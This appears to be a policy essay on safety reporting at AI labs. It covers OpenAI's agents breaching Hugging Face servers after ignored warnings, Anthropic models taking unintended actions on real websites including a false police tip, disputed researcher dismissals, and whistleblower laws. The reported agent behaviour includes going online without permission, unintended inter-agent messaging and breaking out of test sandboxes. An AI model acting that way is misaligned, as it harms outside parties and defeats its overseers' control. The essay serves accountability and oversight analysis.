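In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (Agents are models that carry out tasks with little supervision.) *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. Karl Koch campaigns for AI whistleblowers and founded AIWI, the group that surveys lab staff.

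OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) summarises the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26. Around the end of May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages in a way nobody had intended and going online without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the agents and decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

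Two employees had also emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The New York Times saw the emails, and its story also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told the employees that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the story's account, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

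杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, summarises the story in Chinese. In it, an OpenAI spokesperson says that the company takes every safety report seriously, has channels for staff to raise concerns, and needs to improve faster. The story also quotes independent researchers who had found ways to read OpenAI employees' internal messages and ChatGPT users' conversations, and who said that OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first. These researchers did not work at OpenAI, so making staff less afraid would not have solved this part of the problem.

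The emails are strong evidence that executives heard this warning. They don't show how many other warnings executives received, or how many they acted on.

Better software may not solve the problem either. OpenAI said in late October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the events (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). That would be useful, but OpenAI had weeks of warning from the June 27 alert, and staff chose not to stop the test.

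### What Anthropic's staff did not see

Anthropic published its first account of its own break-ins within days of finding them in late July, and by September 9 it had disclosed all four. There is no public sign that staff had warned about them.

Anthropic disclosed a different group of incidents on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one July case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

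Anthropic's staff reported none of the four faults that led to break-ins, but this doesn't show that they don't report faults. If staff normally reported half of such faults, there would still be about a 6% chance that they would report none of the four, even if the faults were unrelated. All four came from tests by one partner, so a single misunderstanding could explain several of them. Outsiders would also see no reports if an engineer had once had doubts about the partner's tests but kept them private.

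Meta and Google have also disclosed break-ins by their own models. These cases are further evidence that tests were poorly sealed across the industry, but they don't show whether staff felt able to report the problem.

### Error, neglect and slow disclosure

| Case | Who brought it to light | How long it took | Had staff warned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face breach | Hugging Face | OpenAI saw early signs around the end of May and disclosed the breach in July | Yes, two employees, months before |
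| OpenAI, at least one later disclosure | Outside investigators | Weeks | Not known |
| Anthropic, four break-ins | Anthropic, by searching its records | The earliest dated from April, and Anthropic disclosed the first three in late July and the fourth by September 9 | No public sign of it |
| Anthropic, false police tip | Anthropic | About two months | No public sign of it |

Most of what went wrong in these tests looks like honest error. Nobody at Anthropic meant to connect a model to the internet. According to Sabin, OpenAI also discovered that during training it had accidentally rewarded some of the behaviour behind the breach.

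The on-call staff's decision on June 27 was probably also an honest misjudgement. Applying Reason's substitution test means asking whether other on-call engineers who knew the same things would have stopped the test. If executives had made it clear that tests must not fall behind, many probably would have let it continue. Punishing the people on duty that day might teach their successors to stop every test, or to write down less about why they let one continue.

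The executives who received the emails are harder to excuse because someone had told them about the risk. Marx would ask how serious they thought it was. Their choice resembles at-risk behaviour if they thought the monitoring was merely untidy, but it was reckless if they believed the models could attack other companies and went ahead anyway.

Neither side in the dispute about suspicion can easily say how its approach would have helped the two employees whose emails were ignored. They had already written to people who could act. More psychological safety within their team would not have made those people listen, and the employees had nothing to expose inside the company that its leaders did not already know.

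Executives might have taken the emails more seriously if either employee could have earned a large bounty by giving them to a regulator. But they must already have known that an email can reach a newspaper, as these did, and that did not change their answer. Their response may also discourage later reports, because doubt that anyone will act was one of the two most common reasons for holding back among Beri and Baker's whistleblowers.

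Among the 2026 cases, OpenAI's slow disclosures come closest to concealment. Koch lists incidents involving a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government agencies' websites. He says OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." A company may need time to work out what its models did before announcing anything. Still, several people at OpenAI presumably knew, and a large enough reward might have persuaded one of them to tell the victims.

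That strengthens the case for rewarding people who report on a company. It gives less support to the idea that engineers should watch each other, because none of the public cases involves an employee hiding a mistake from colleagues. But such cases would be the least likely to become public, so their absence is weak evidence.

Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to OpenAI about the breach, and OpenAI replied on August 31. According to Constantin, Casar and 19 other House Democrats later complained that the reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. Whoever drafted the reply may have left the warnings out deliberately or may never have heard of them.

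### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach. Wang, a programme manager, co-led the work of setting out evidence that models were safe.

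The investigation into the three reportedly began with a leak. On September 1, the news site The Information reported on Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design was said to make its reasoning harder for people to read. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting, OpenAI looked for the source. Its security team called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

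OpenAI reportedly found that they had used disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher then at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. It suspected them of passing on details of its model designs. They deny ever sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with several clear violations of its information policies. On October 9 it posted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called the matter a breach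 of trust but did not say what each researcher had done.

On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. In it, they deny giving The Information its story and say the article harmed their effort to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Each of them also posted a personal account. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports on those posts and OpenAI's response.

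| | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He told his managers about the work and removed sensitive details before sharing documents |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access, and she reported opening one email by accident |

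Korbak says OpenAI gave him this reason in conversation but never in writing. The company's head of safety told him OpenAI no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI has not linked the dismissals to METR or the breach. Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both sides may be sincere about Balesni. He could have removed everything he thought was sensitive and still shared details that OpenAI wanted to protect. Judging who was right would require comparing the documents with the rules in force at the time, and neither is public. The letter also states that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies and that he believed senior staff supported it. Those people could confirm or deny this.

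The disappearing messages are also hard to interpret. Someone passing on secrets would have a good reason to use them, but so would someone who studies security or who didn't want old conversations to sit on a phone. If the messages are gone, no one can use them to clear the researchers or to show what they shared.

The timing made the dismissals look worse. On September 12, Altman had publicly said that giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have was "a great idea." Two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord under which companies would work with outside auditors or evaluators. Koch argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly fired people for allegedly doing so. That fairly describes how it looks if Korbak's account is right, but if OpenAI's is right, the company could support outside evaluation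 and still punish staff who broke its rules.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Korbak and colleagues now ask OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A clear rule would also help OpenAI, because an employee who broke it could not easily claim to have been confused.

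### The email Wang says she opened by accident

Wang's case matters most for self-reporting, because she says she reported her own mistake. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but it didn't, and she could not remove it herself. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own without marking whose they were, and one day she clicked on a sensitive message of the executive's. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

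If that is the whole story, OpenAI punished someone for an accident that its own IT department had made likely and that she reported almost at once. Most people with a mixed inbox would eventually click on the wrong message, so she would not be at fault under Reason's test. An airline with the policy Marx describes would not have blamed her.

OpenAI says it found a pattern of violations, so the email may have been a small part of its case, or she may have done something else she has not mentioned. She may also have opened the email on purpose and reported it as cover. OpenAI has not published anything that would show which account is true.

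An independent reviewer could check much of her story without reading the sensitive email. IT should have a record of when she first asked to have her access removed. The mail system may have a record of when she opened the message and how long she kept it open, and the executive should still have her report. If the dates match her story, OpenAI would need to explain what else she did. If she never asked IT to remove her access, her story would be much harder to believe.

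Wang's former colleagues have to decide whether to report their own mistakes before anyone settles why OpenAI dismissed her. Suppose one of them opens the wrong file next month and nobody else knows. That person has heard that Wang reported a similar mistake and then lost her job, but has not heard OpenAI's evidence for a different explanation. Reporting would seem more dangerous, even if OpenAI had a good reason to dismiss her. RaDonda Vaught's conviction also made reporting seem more dangerous to some nurses who knew the case only from the news.

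OpenAI could reduce that fear without discussing Wang. It could promise not to discipline anyone who opens something by accident and reports it promptly, and ask someone outside management to review any case where an employee says the company broke that promise.

### Are colleagues afraid to speak?

Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they did before. Wang warned in her post that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next. All three have friends at OpenAI and probably know the mood there well. But they also want to show that the company treated them badly, and their letter came only a week after they left.

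The period before the dismissals gives a rough idea of what could be lost. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, and the three describe a company where staff could disagree openly and consult outside experts. In 2024, all four then-current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 open letter withheld their names. If a similar petition attracted only 40 signatures next year, that would suggest that staff had become more afraid or had changed their minds about the subject.

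Some people with knowledge of OpenAI kept talking to reporters after the dismissals, and five of them described its security problems to Reuters for a story published in November. That doesn't mean staff feel safe inside the company, since people sometimes call a reporter because they don't trust their managers. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, whose writer has worked with many whistleblowers, finds that they usually raise a problem informally, often more than once, and then try an official channel before they approach the media.

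Any fear may also affect some reports more than others. OpenAI has accused the three of mishandling information, so an engineer could reasonably conclude that it is still safe to tell a manager about an open connection but dangerous to mention it to METR. Losing these outside conversations would still matter, because a researcher with a vague worry about a model's behaviour might want to ask someone at another organisation whether they have seen anything similar. A yes would give the researcher a much stronger concern to take to a manager.

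Casar and the other House Democrats sent Altman 11 sets of questions on October 29 and asked for answers by November 13. According to Constantin, they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and they wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. A full answer about other dismissals would show whether these three were exceptions.

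### The recording device in the conference room

OpenAI has good reasons to be suspicious of some people. On October 13, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The details come from a Reuters story, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026). According to a court filing, the engineer, a Saudi national, used an internal AI tool to look up which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who had tried to recruit him for a new AI company. The charge is unproven, and his lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

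If the charge is true, no amount of trust would have led this engineer to report himself, because a just-culture policy offers a spy nothing he wants. An alert colleague might notice odd questions about an executive's travel. Hanson designed bounties for this kind of deliberate, hidden act, and a reward for exposing it would probably not frighten an engineer who had misread a network setting.

We can learn much less from the case about the three researchers. The arrest became public 12 days after OpenAI dismissed them, and nobody has accused them of helping a foreign government. The case does help explain why a lab might investigate leaks aggressively.

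Five sources told Reuters that employees had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Some staff left these conversations believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that leaders of AI companies feel unable to give up speed for security.

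OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working. It said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled repositories, and that the shared repository does not contain model weights. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the sources. The warnings may have contributed to that move, although the Hugging Face breach in July is a more obvious explanation.

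In these complaints, as in the emails about monitoring, employees told the company's leaders about a danger and, by their account, the leaders chose speed. OpenAI's critics on security and its critics on safety reporting both wanted managers to listen sooner, so they have more in common than the dismissals suggest.

Tighter security can make safety problems harder to find. Suppose each person who sees a test's results has a 1% chance of noticing a particular flaw. If 200 people can see the results, the chance that somebody notices is about 87%. If the lab limits access to 20 people, the chance falls to about 18%. A lab could deal with this by giving a few people from other teams access to every important test and asking them to look for mistakes.

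### What insiders tell a campaign group

The best-known accounts of distrust across several labs come from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). In 2025 it said that many of the current and former staff it interviewed did not know about, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One person felt uncomfortable even asking how the system worked. Another expected that using it would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal.

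The second remark suggests that public disputes tend to miss less visible retaliation. A dismissal has a date and an official reason, which people can argue about. But if a manager stops inviting someone to important meetings after a safety report, even that person may not be sure why. A company could therefore truthfully say it had never fired anyone for reporting while its staff had good reason to keep quiet.

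AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group are probably less happy with their employer than most. The group was also campaigning at the time for labs to publish their whistleblowing policies, and the interviews supported that cause. Still, it had formed a tolerable impression of the system at one or more of the companies. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent the group a legal demand to stop campaigning.

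AIWI developed a survey with Coventry University that asks staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI what concerns they have, what stops them from raising those concerns, and what happens when they do. The results could be useful evidence, but in June 2026 AIWI was still collecting answers and had not published any results. AIWI advises respondents on a work device to switch to a personal one.

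The results will need careful reading. Every question is optional, including the one about where the person works, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. It checks that people work at a lab partly by asking small questions that only an insider could answer. Frightened staff may avoid the survey, while angry staff may be especially keen to complete it. A single survey cannot show whether people became more afraid after October 1 unless AIWI separates the answers it received before and after that date.

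### Figures that no lab is known to publish

Labs could answer some of these questions with their own records. AIWI has asked them to publish how often staff use their internal reporting channels and what happens to each concern. In late 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI was the only major AI company to have published its whistleblowing policy, but it had not committed to publishing those figures. Anthropic was about to publish its policy, and it was unclear whether the company would commit to publishing the figures. No lab is known to have since published figures showing whether reporting rose or fell.

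Outsiders therefore cannot test claims about the effect of the dismissals. OpenAI's managers may know whether the number of reports has held steady or collapsed since October. Even they could misread the numbers, because the Hugging Face breach probably made staff more alert to faults in tests, regardless of how it affected their trust in the company.

Useful figures would separate self-reports from reports about colleagues and managers, and would show how many people gave their names and how long the lab took to answer each warning. Such figures would have listed OpenAI's two emails as warnings that executives had answered and rejected months before the breach. A lab that searched its records for faults, as Anthropic did in July, could also publish how many it found and how many of those someone had already reported.

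## What present laws and company policies protect

No lab is known to publish figures on its staff's safety reports. But from January 2027, a California law, SB 53, will require the state's attorney general to send the legislature an annual summary of the warnings it has reviewed from AI company staff. The law also protects some of the people who send those warnings.

Most of the rules in force or before Congress protect people who report that an employer has broken the law or is ignoring a serious danger. They give much less protection to someone who wants to admit a harmless mistake. Unlike the bill on chip smuggling, they offer no reward for reporting.

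### What SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. It bars them from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a problem, or from using a contract to prevent the report. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", or that the company has broken the law's safety rules.

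A risk counts as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If testers thought a model might shut down a hospital's computers and kill ten patients, the danger would be too small to count.

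SB 53 protects staff who report that their company has broken the law's own rules, which Tech Policy Press overlooks when it criticises the law for protecting safety disclosures only above the 50-person threshold. The rules forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also follow the safety framework they publish. In Bullock and Arnold's example, a lab misrepresents its cyberattack tests to the public. A safety tester who reported that today would probably be protected without having to show that 50 people were in danger.

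A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That should include people who test models for dangerous abilities, but probably not an engineer who works on billing. The protection is for employees, so it probably leaves out contractors and the staff of outside testing firms.

Covered employees can report to a manager, to a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, to the state attorney general or to a federal authority. The list does not include journalists or outside researchers.

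The larger developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. Every month, they must tell the employee who made the report how the investigation is going and what they have done in response. Every quarter, they must share the reports with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring had qualified for this channel, the directors should have seen it within about three months.

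*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving the government ways to check them. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. SB 53's protection for staff is one of the checks, because officials can't ask about a hidden test result unless someone tells them it exists.

### The late amendments

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The California Legislature's bill analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, and the governor signed the bill on September 29.

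SB 53 leaves California's older whistleblower law in place for employees outside the safety team. That law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, which now includes a violation of SB 53. A billing engineer who learned that the lab had lied about its tests could therefore still report it. Neither law protects employees outside the safety team who report a danger that breaks no law.

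| | Reports a breach of the law | Reports a danger that breaks no law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Protected | Protected if the danger is catastrophic |
| Other employees | Protected under the older law | Probably not protected |

That gap is real, since the billing engineer may be the one who notices customers' data leaking into a test. But "illusion" is too strong, because even Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with recognising that staff need a secure channel and requiring companies to post notices of employees' rights.

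SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. According to Tech Policy Press, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An outsider can't tell which account is right, and much depends in such disputes on who has the burden of proof. Under SB 53, a covered employee must show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

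A judge can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider whether the punishment would scare other covered employees away from reporting.

### When a danger breaks no law

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with five colleagues, would protect more people and more kinds of report. It covers current and former employees and contractors. They could report:

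- a breach of federal law related to AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise acquire an advanced AI system.

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal government employees. Courts applying it consider how likely the harm is, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. According to Tech Policy Press, they have not required a catastrophe. A warning that a particular model has twice escaped its sandbox, and that the lab plans to connect it to customers' systems on Monday, would probably qualify, but a general fear that AI will end badly would not.

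SB 53 uses almost the same words but ties them to catastrophic risk, so the hospital example would not qualify in California but could under the Senate bill. LawAI considers this the Senate bill's most important feature, because much of what worries AI staff breaks no law. According to Tech Policy Press, it is unclear whether present law would have protected someone at OpenAI who had foreseen the Hugging Face breach and warned a federal agency.

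The standard is less useful for early doubts. A researcher who found Mythos Preview's notes to "the reviewer" odd could not have said what harm might follow, or when. The wording may also exclude the first person to tell a manager about a danger, since the bill protects reports of a *failure to respond* and the manager has not yet had a chance to respond. A court might read the bill generously, but protecting reports of the danger itself would be safer.

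Under the bill, employees who proved retaliation would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. An engineer earning $400,000 a year who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million for lost pay, plus interest. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to force these disputes into private arbitration.

### Three proposals in Congress

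The Senate bill went to the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups have urged the HELP Committee's chairman to back the bill. AIWI also supports it but wants stronger protections.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Grassley's original bill already included contractors, although Tech Policy Press credits the amendment with adding them. The amendment's main advantage is a better chance of a vote.

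Filing an amendment does not put it in the bill. The Congressional Record (2026) for June 24 lists dozens of proposed amendments to the defence bill that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", which means senators could call them up later. In early December, Congress was still discussing what to put in the bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026).

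The third proposal is *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives discussion draft. Its protections against retaliation are much like those in Grassley's bill, including double back pay, but its definition of an "AI violation" covers only breaches of federal law. It omits security lapses and failures to respond to a danger, which Grassley's bill includes.

The draft may still protect reports of dangers through a cross-reference to the law for federal employees, whose list of protected disclosures includes substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. However, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions only reports of violations of federal AI law. An employee who relied on this cross-reference would therefore risk relying on a technical reading that one of the draft's sponsors left out of the summary.

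The draft could also weaken protection in California. For three years, it would stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. General employment laws would still apply, but it is unclear whether SB 53's protections for safety staff would. If they did not, those staff could lose their right to an anonymous channel and monthly updates, neither of which the draft's whistleblower section requires. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would extend leading state protections nationwide, which is true of the ban on retaliation but not of everything California requires.

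Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on June 4 (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of the draft in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that bill mainly covers transparency, independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

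Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). There is no sign that any of the three proposals to protect AI whistleblowers had become law by early December.

### Europe's wider circle

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects more people than the American proposals do, including job applicants and colleagues who help someone make a report. AIWI points out that Grassley's bill covers only employees and contractors.

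Europeans can report inside the company or to the authorities. They can also go to the press in some cases, for example if the authorities fail to act or the public faces imminent danger. If an employer then punishes them, the employer has to prove that it had a good reason unrelated to the report.

The directive covers breaches of particular EU laws, so it does not protect every warning about a danger. But it also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of those laws as a breach, even if the conduct doesn't technically violate them. That could help someone who sees a lab follow the wording of a safety rule while making the required test so easy that a model can't fail it. These protections could apply to an employee in Paris but probably not to a colleague in San Francisco.

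The AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and officials can send them questions without learning who they are. The tool may also be useful to staff outside Europe, but it cannot protect them if their employer works out who sent the report.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to Edmondson's idea of psychological safety. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of such a culture include that staff can challenge decisions about risk, say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising problems, and use the reporting channels. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

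These signs are well chosen, because a survey can detect fear that never leads to a lawsuit. But a company that runs its own survey can choose the questions, and staff who distrust management may not believe the survey is anonymous.

### What labs promise their staff

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith and directs them to an anonymous hotline. The same month, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that staff could anonymously report violations of the company's own safety policy, with a way for reports to reach the board. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

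The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, graded seven companies in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and added that the company had done so only after news reports about its restrictive agreements.

Publishing a policy helps because outsiders can look for loopholes and employees can read it without asking for a copy. But publication is a poor measure of whether people feel safe. OpenAI did best on publication, yet that did not prevent the ignored warning or the disputed dismissals.

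The White House accord of September 29, 2026 adds outside checks. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027.

An auditor could check a lab's test records against its staff's reports. But the commitments are voluntary, so they give an employee no obvious way to sue. Staff will need written rules on what they may tell auditors, to avoid disputes like the one over Korbak's contact with METR.

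### Which reports each rule protects

The laws mostly classify reports by how serious the problem is, not by who caused it, so they treat an engineer's report of their own mistake and a report of a teammate's similarly.

| Rule | Whom it protects | A mistake by oneself or a teammate | Management hiding a danger | Reports outside the company | Relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Safety staff | Only if it creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the Act | Yes, on the same terms | State attorney general and federal authorities | Outside checks |
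| Senate bill and defence amendment | Employees and contractors | If it is a security lapse or breaks federal law | Yes | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Outside checks |
| Great American AI Act | Employees and contractors | If it breaks federal law | If it breaks federal law, and perhaps otherwise | Regulators, law enforcement and Congress | Outside checks |
| EU directive | Workers, applicants and helpers | If it breaches the AI Act | If it breaches the AI Act | Authorities, and sometimes the press | Outside checks |
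| EU code of practice | Staff of companies that sign | Encouraged | Encouraged | Authorities | Mostly trust |
| Company policies | Staff | Depends on the policy | Yes, if the company keeps its word | Depends on the policy | Trust |
| White House accord | Nobody directly | No protection | Auditors may discover it | Through auditors | Outside checks |

### If the engineer is dismissed

Could the engineer win a case if they told a manager about the open connection, which the model never used, and the lab fired them?

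Under SB 53, someone who sets up safety tests is probably a covered employee. But an internet connection that did no harm and that the engineer has already closed is not a catastrophic danger. The engineer might have a stronger case arguing that the lab broke its own rules. If the lab's published framework promises to run risky tests without internet access, the open connection may have violated the framework, and therefore SB 53. Oddly, this means a lab that makes precise promises gives its engineers more protection than one that promises only to take "appropriate precautions".

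Grassley's bill would help more, because it covers any security lapse that could let someone acquire an advanced AI system. It sets no minimum amount of harm, does not require the employer to have done anything wrong, and protects reports to a supervisor. If the test environment held a leading model and the connection could have let someone copy it, the engineer's report would probably qualify. The Great American AI Act has no such category, so under it the engineer would need to point to a breach of federal law. In Europe, an engineer might argue that the connection breached the AI Act's duty to keep the most capable models secure.

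Even then, the lab could reply that it dismissed the engineer for the mistake and not for reporting it. Under SB 53, the test is whether the lab would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons if the engineer had never reported. The engineer could argue that nobody else knew, so there would have been no dismissal without the report, while the lab could argue that carelessness is an independent reason and that it would have dismissed anyone whose open connection came to light. The law's wording does not settle which argument should win. The lab could make a similar argument under the EU directive, which does not excuse reporters for conduct that was unnecessary to reveal the breach, since an engineer can report an open connection without having left it open.

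None of these laws or bills reliably protects the engineer, because none bars employers from using a person's own report as evidence of their mistake. Denmark's patient safety law does. American aviation regulators go further and waive penalties for many unintentional violations.

The manager who leaves the mistake out of the safety documents is in a weaker position. If the omission made the lab's public statements about catastrophic risk misleading, an engineer who reported the manager could rely on SB 53 and would not be admitting fault for the omission. But the engineer would still have to admit to the open connection, and might keep quiet about both.

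A lab could promise in its employment contracts not to discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly. An engineer could then sue if the lab broke the promise.
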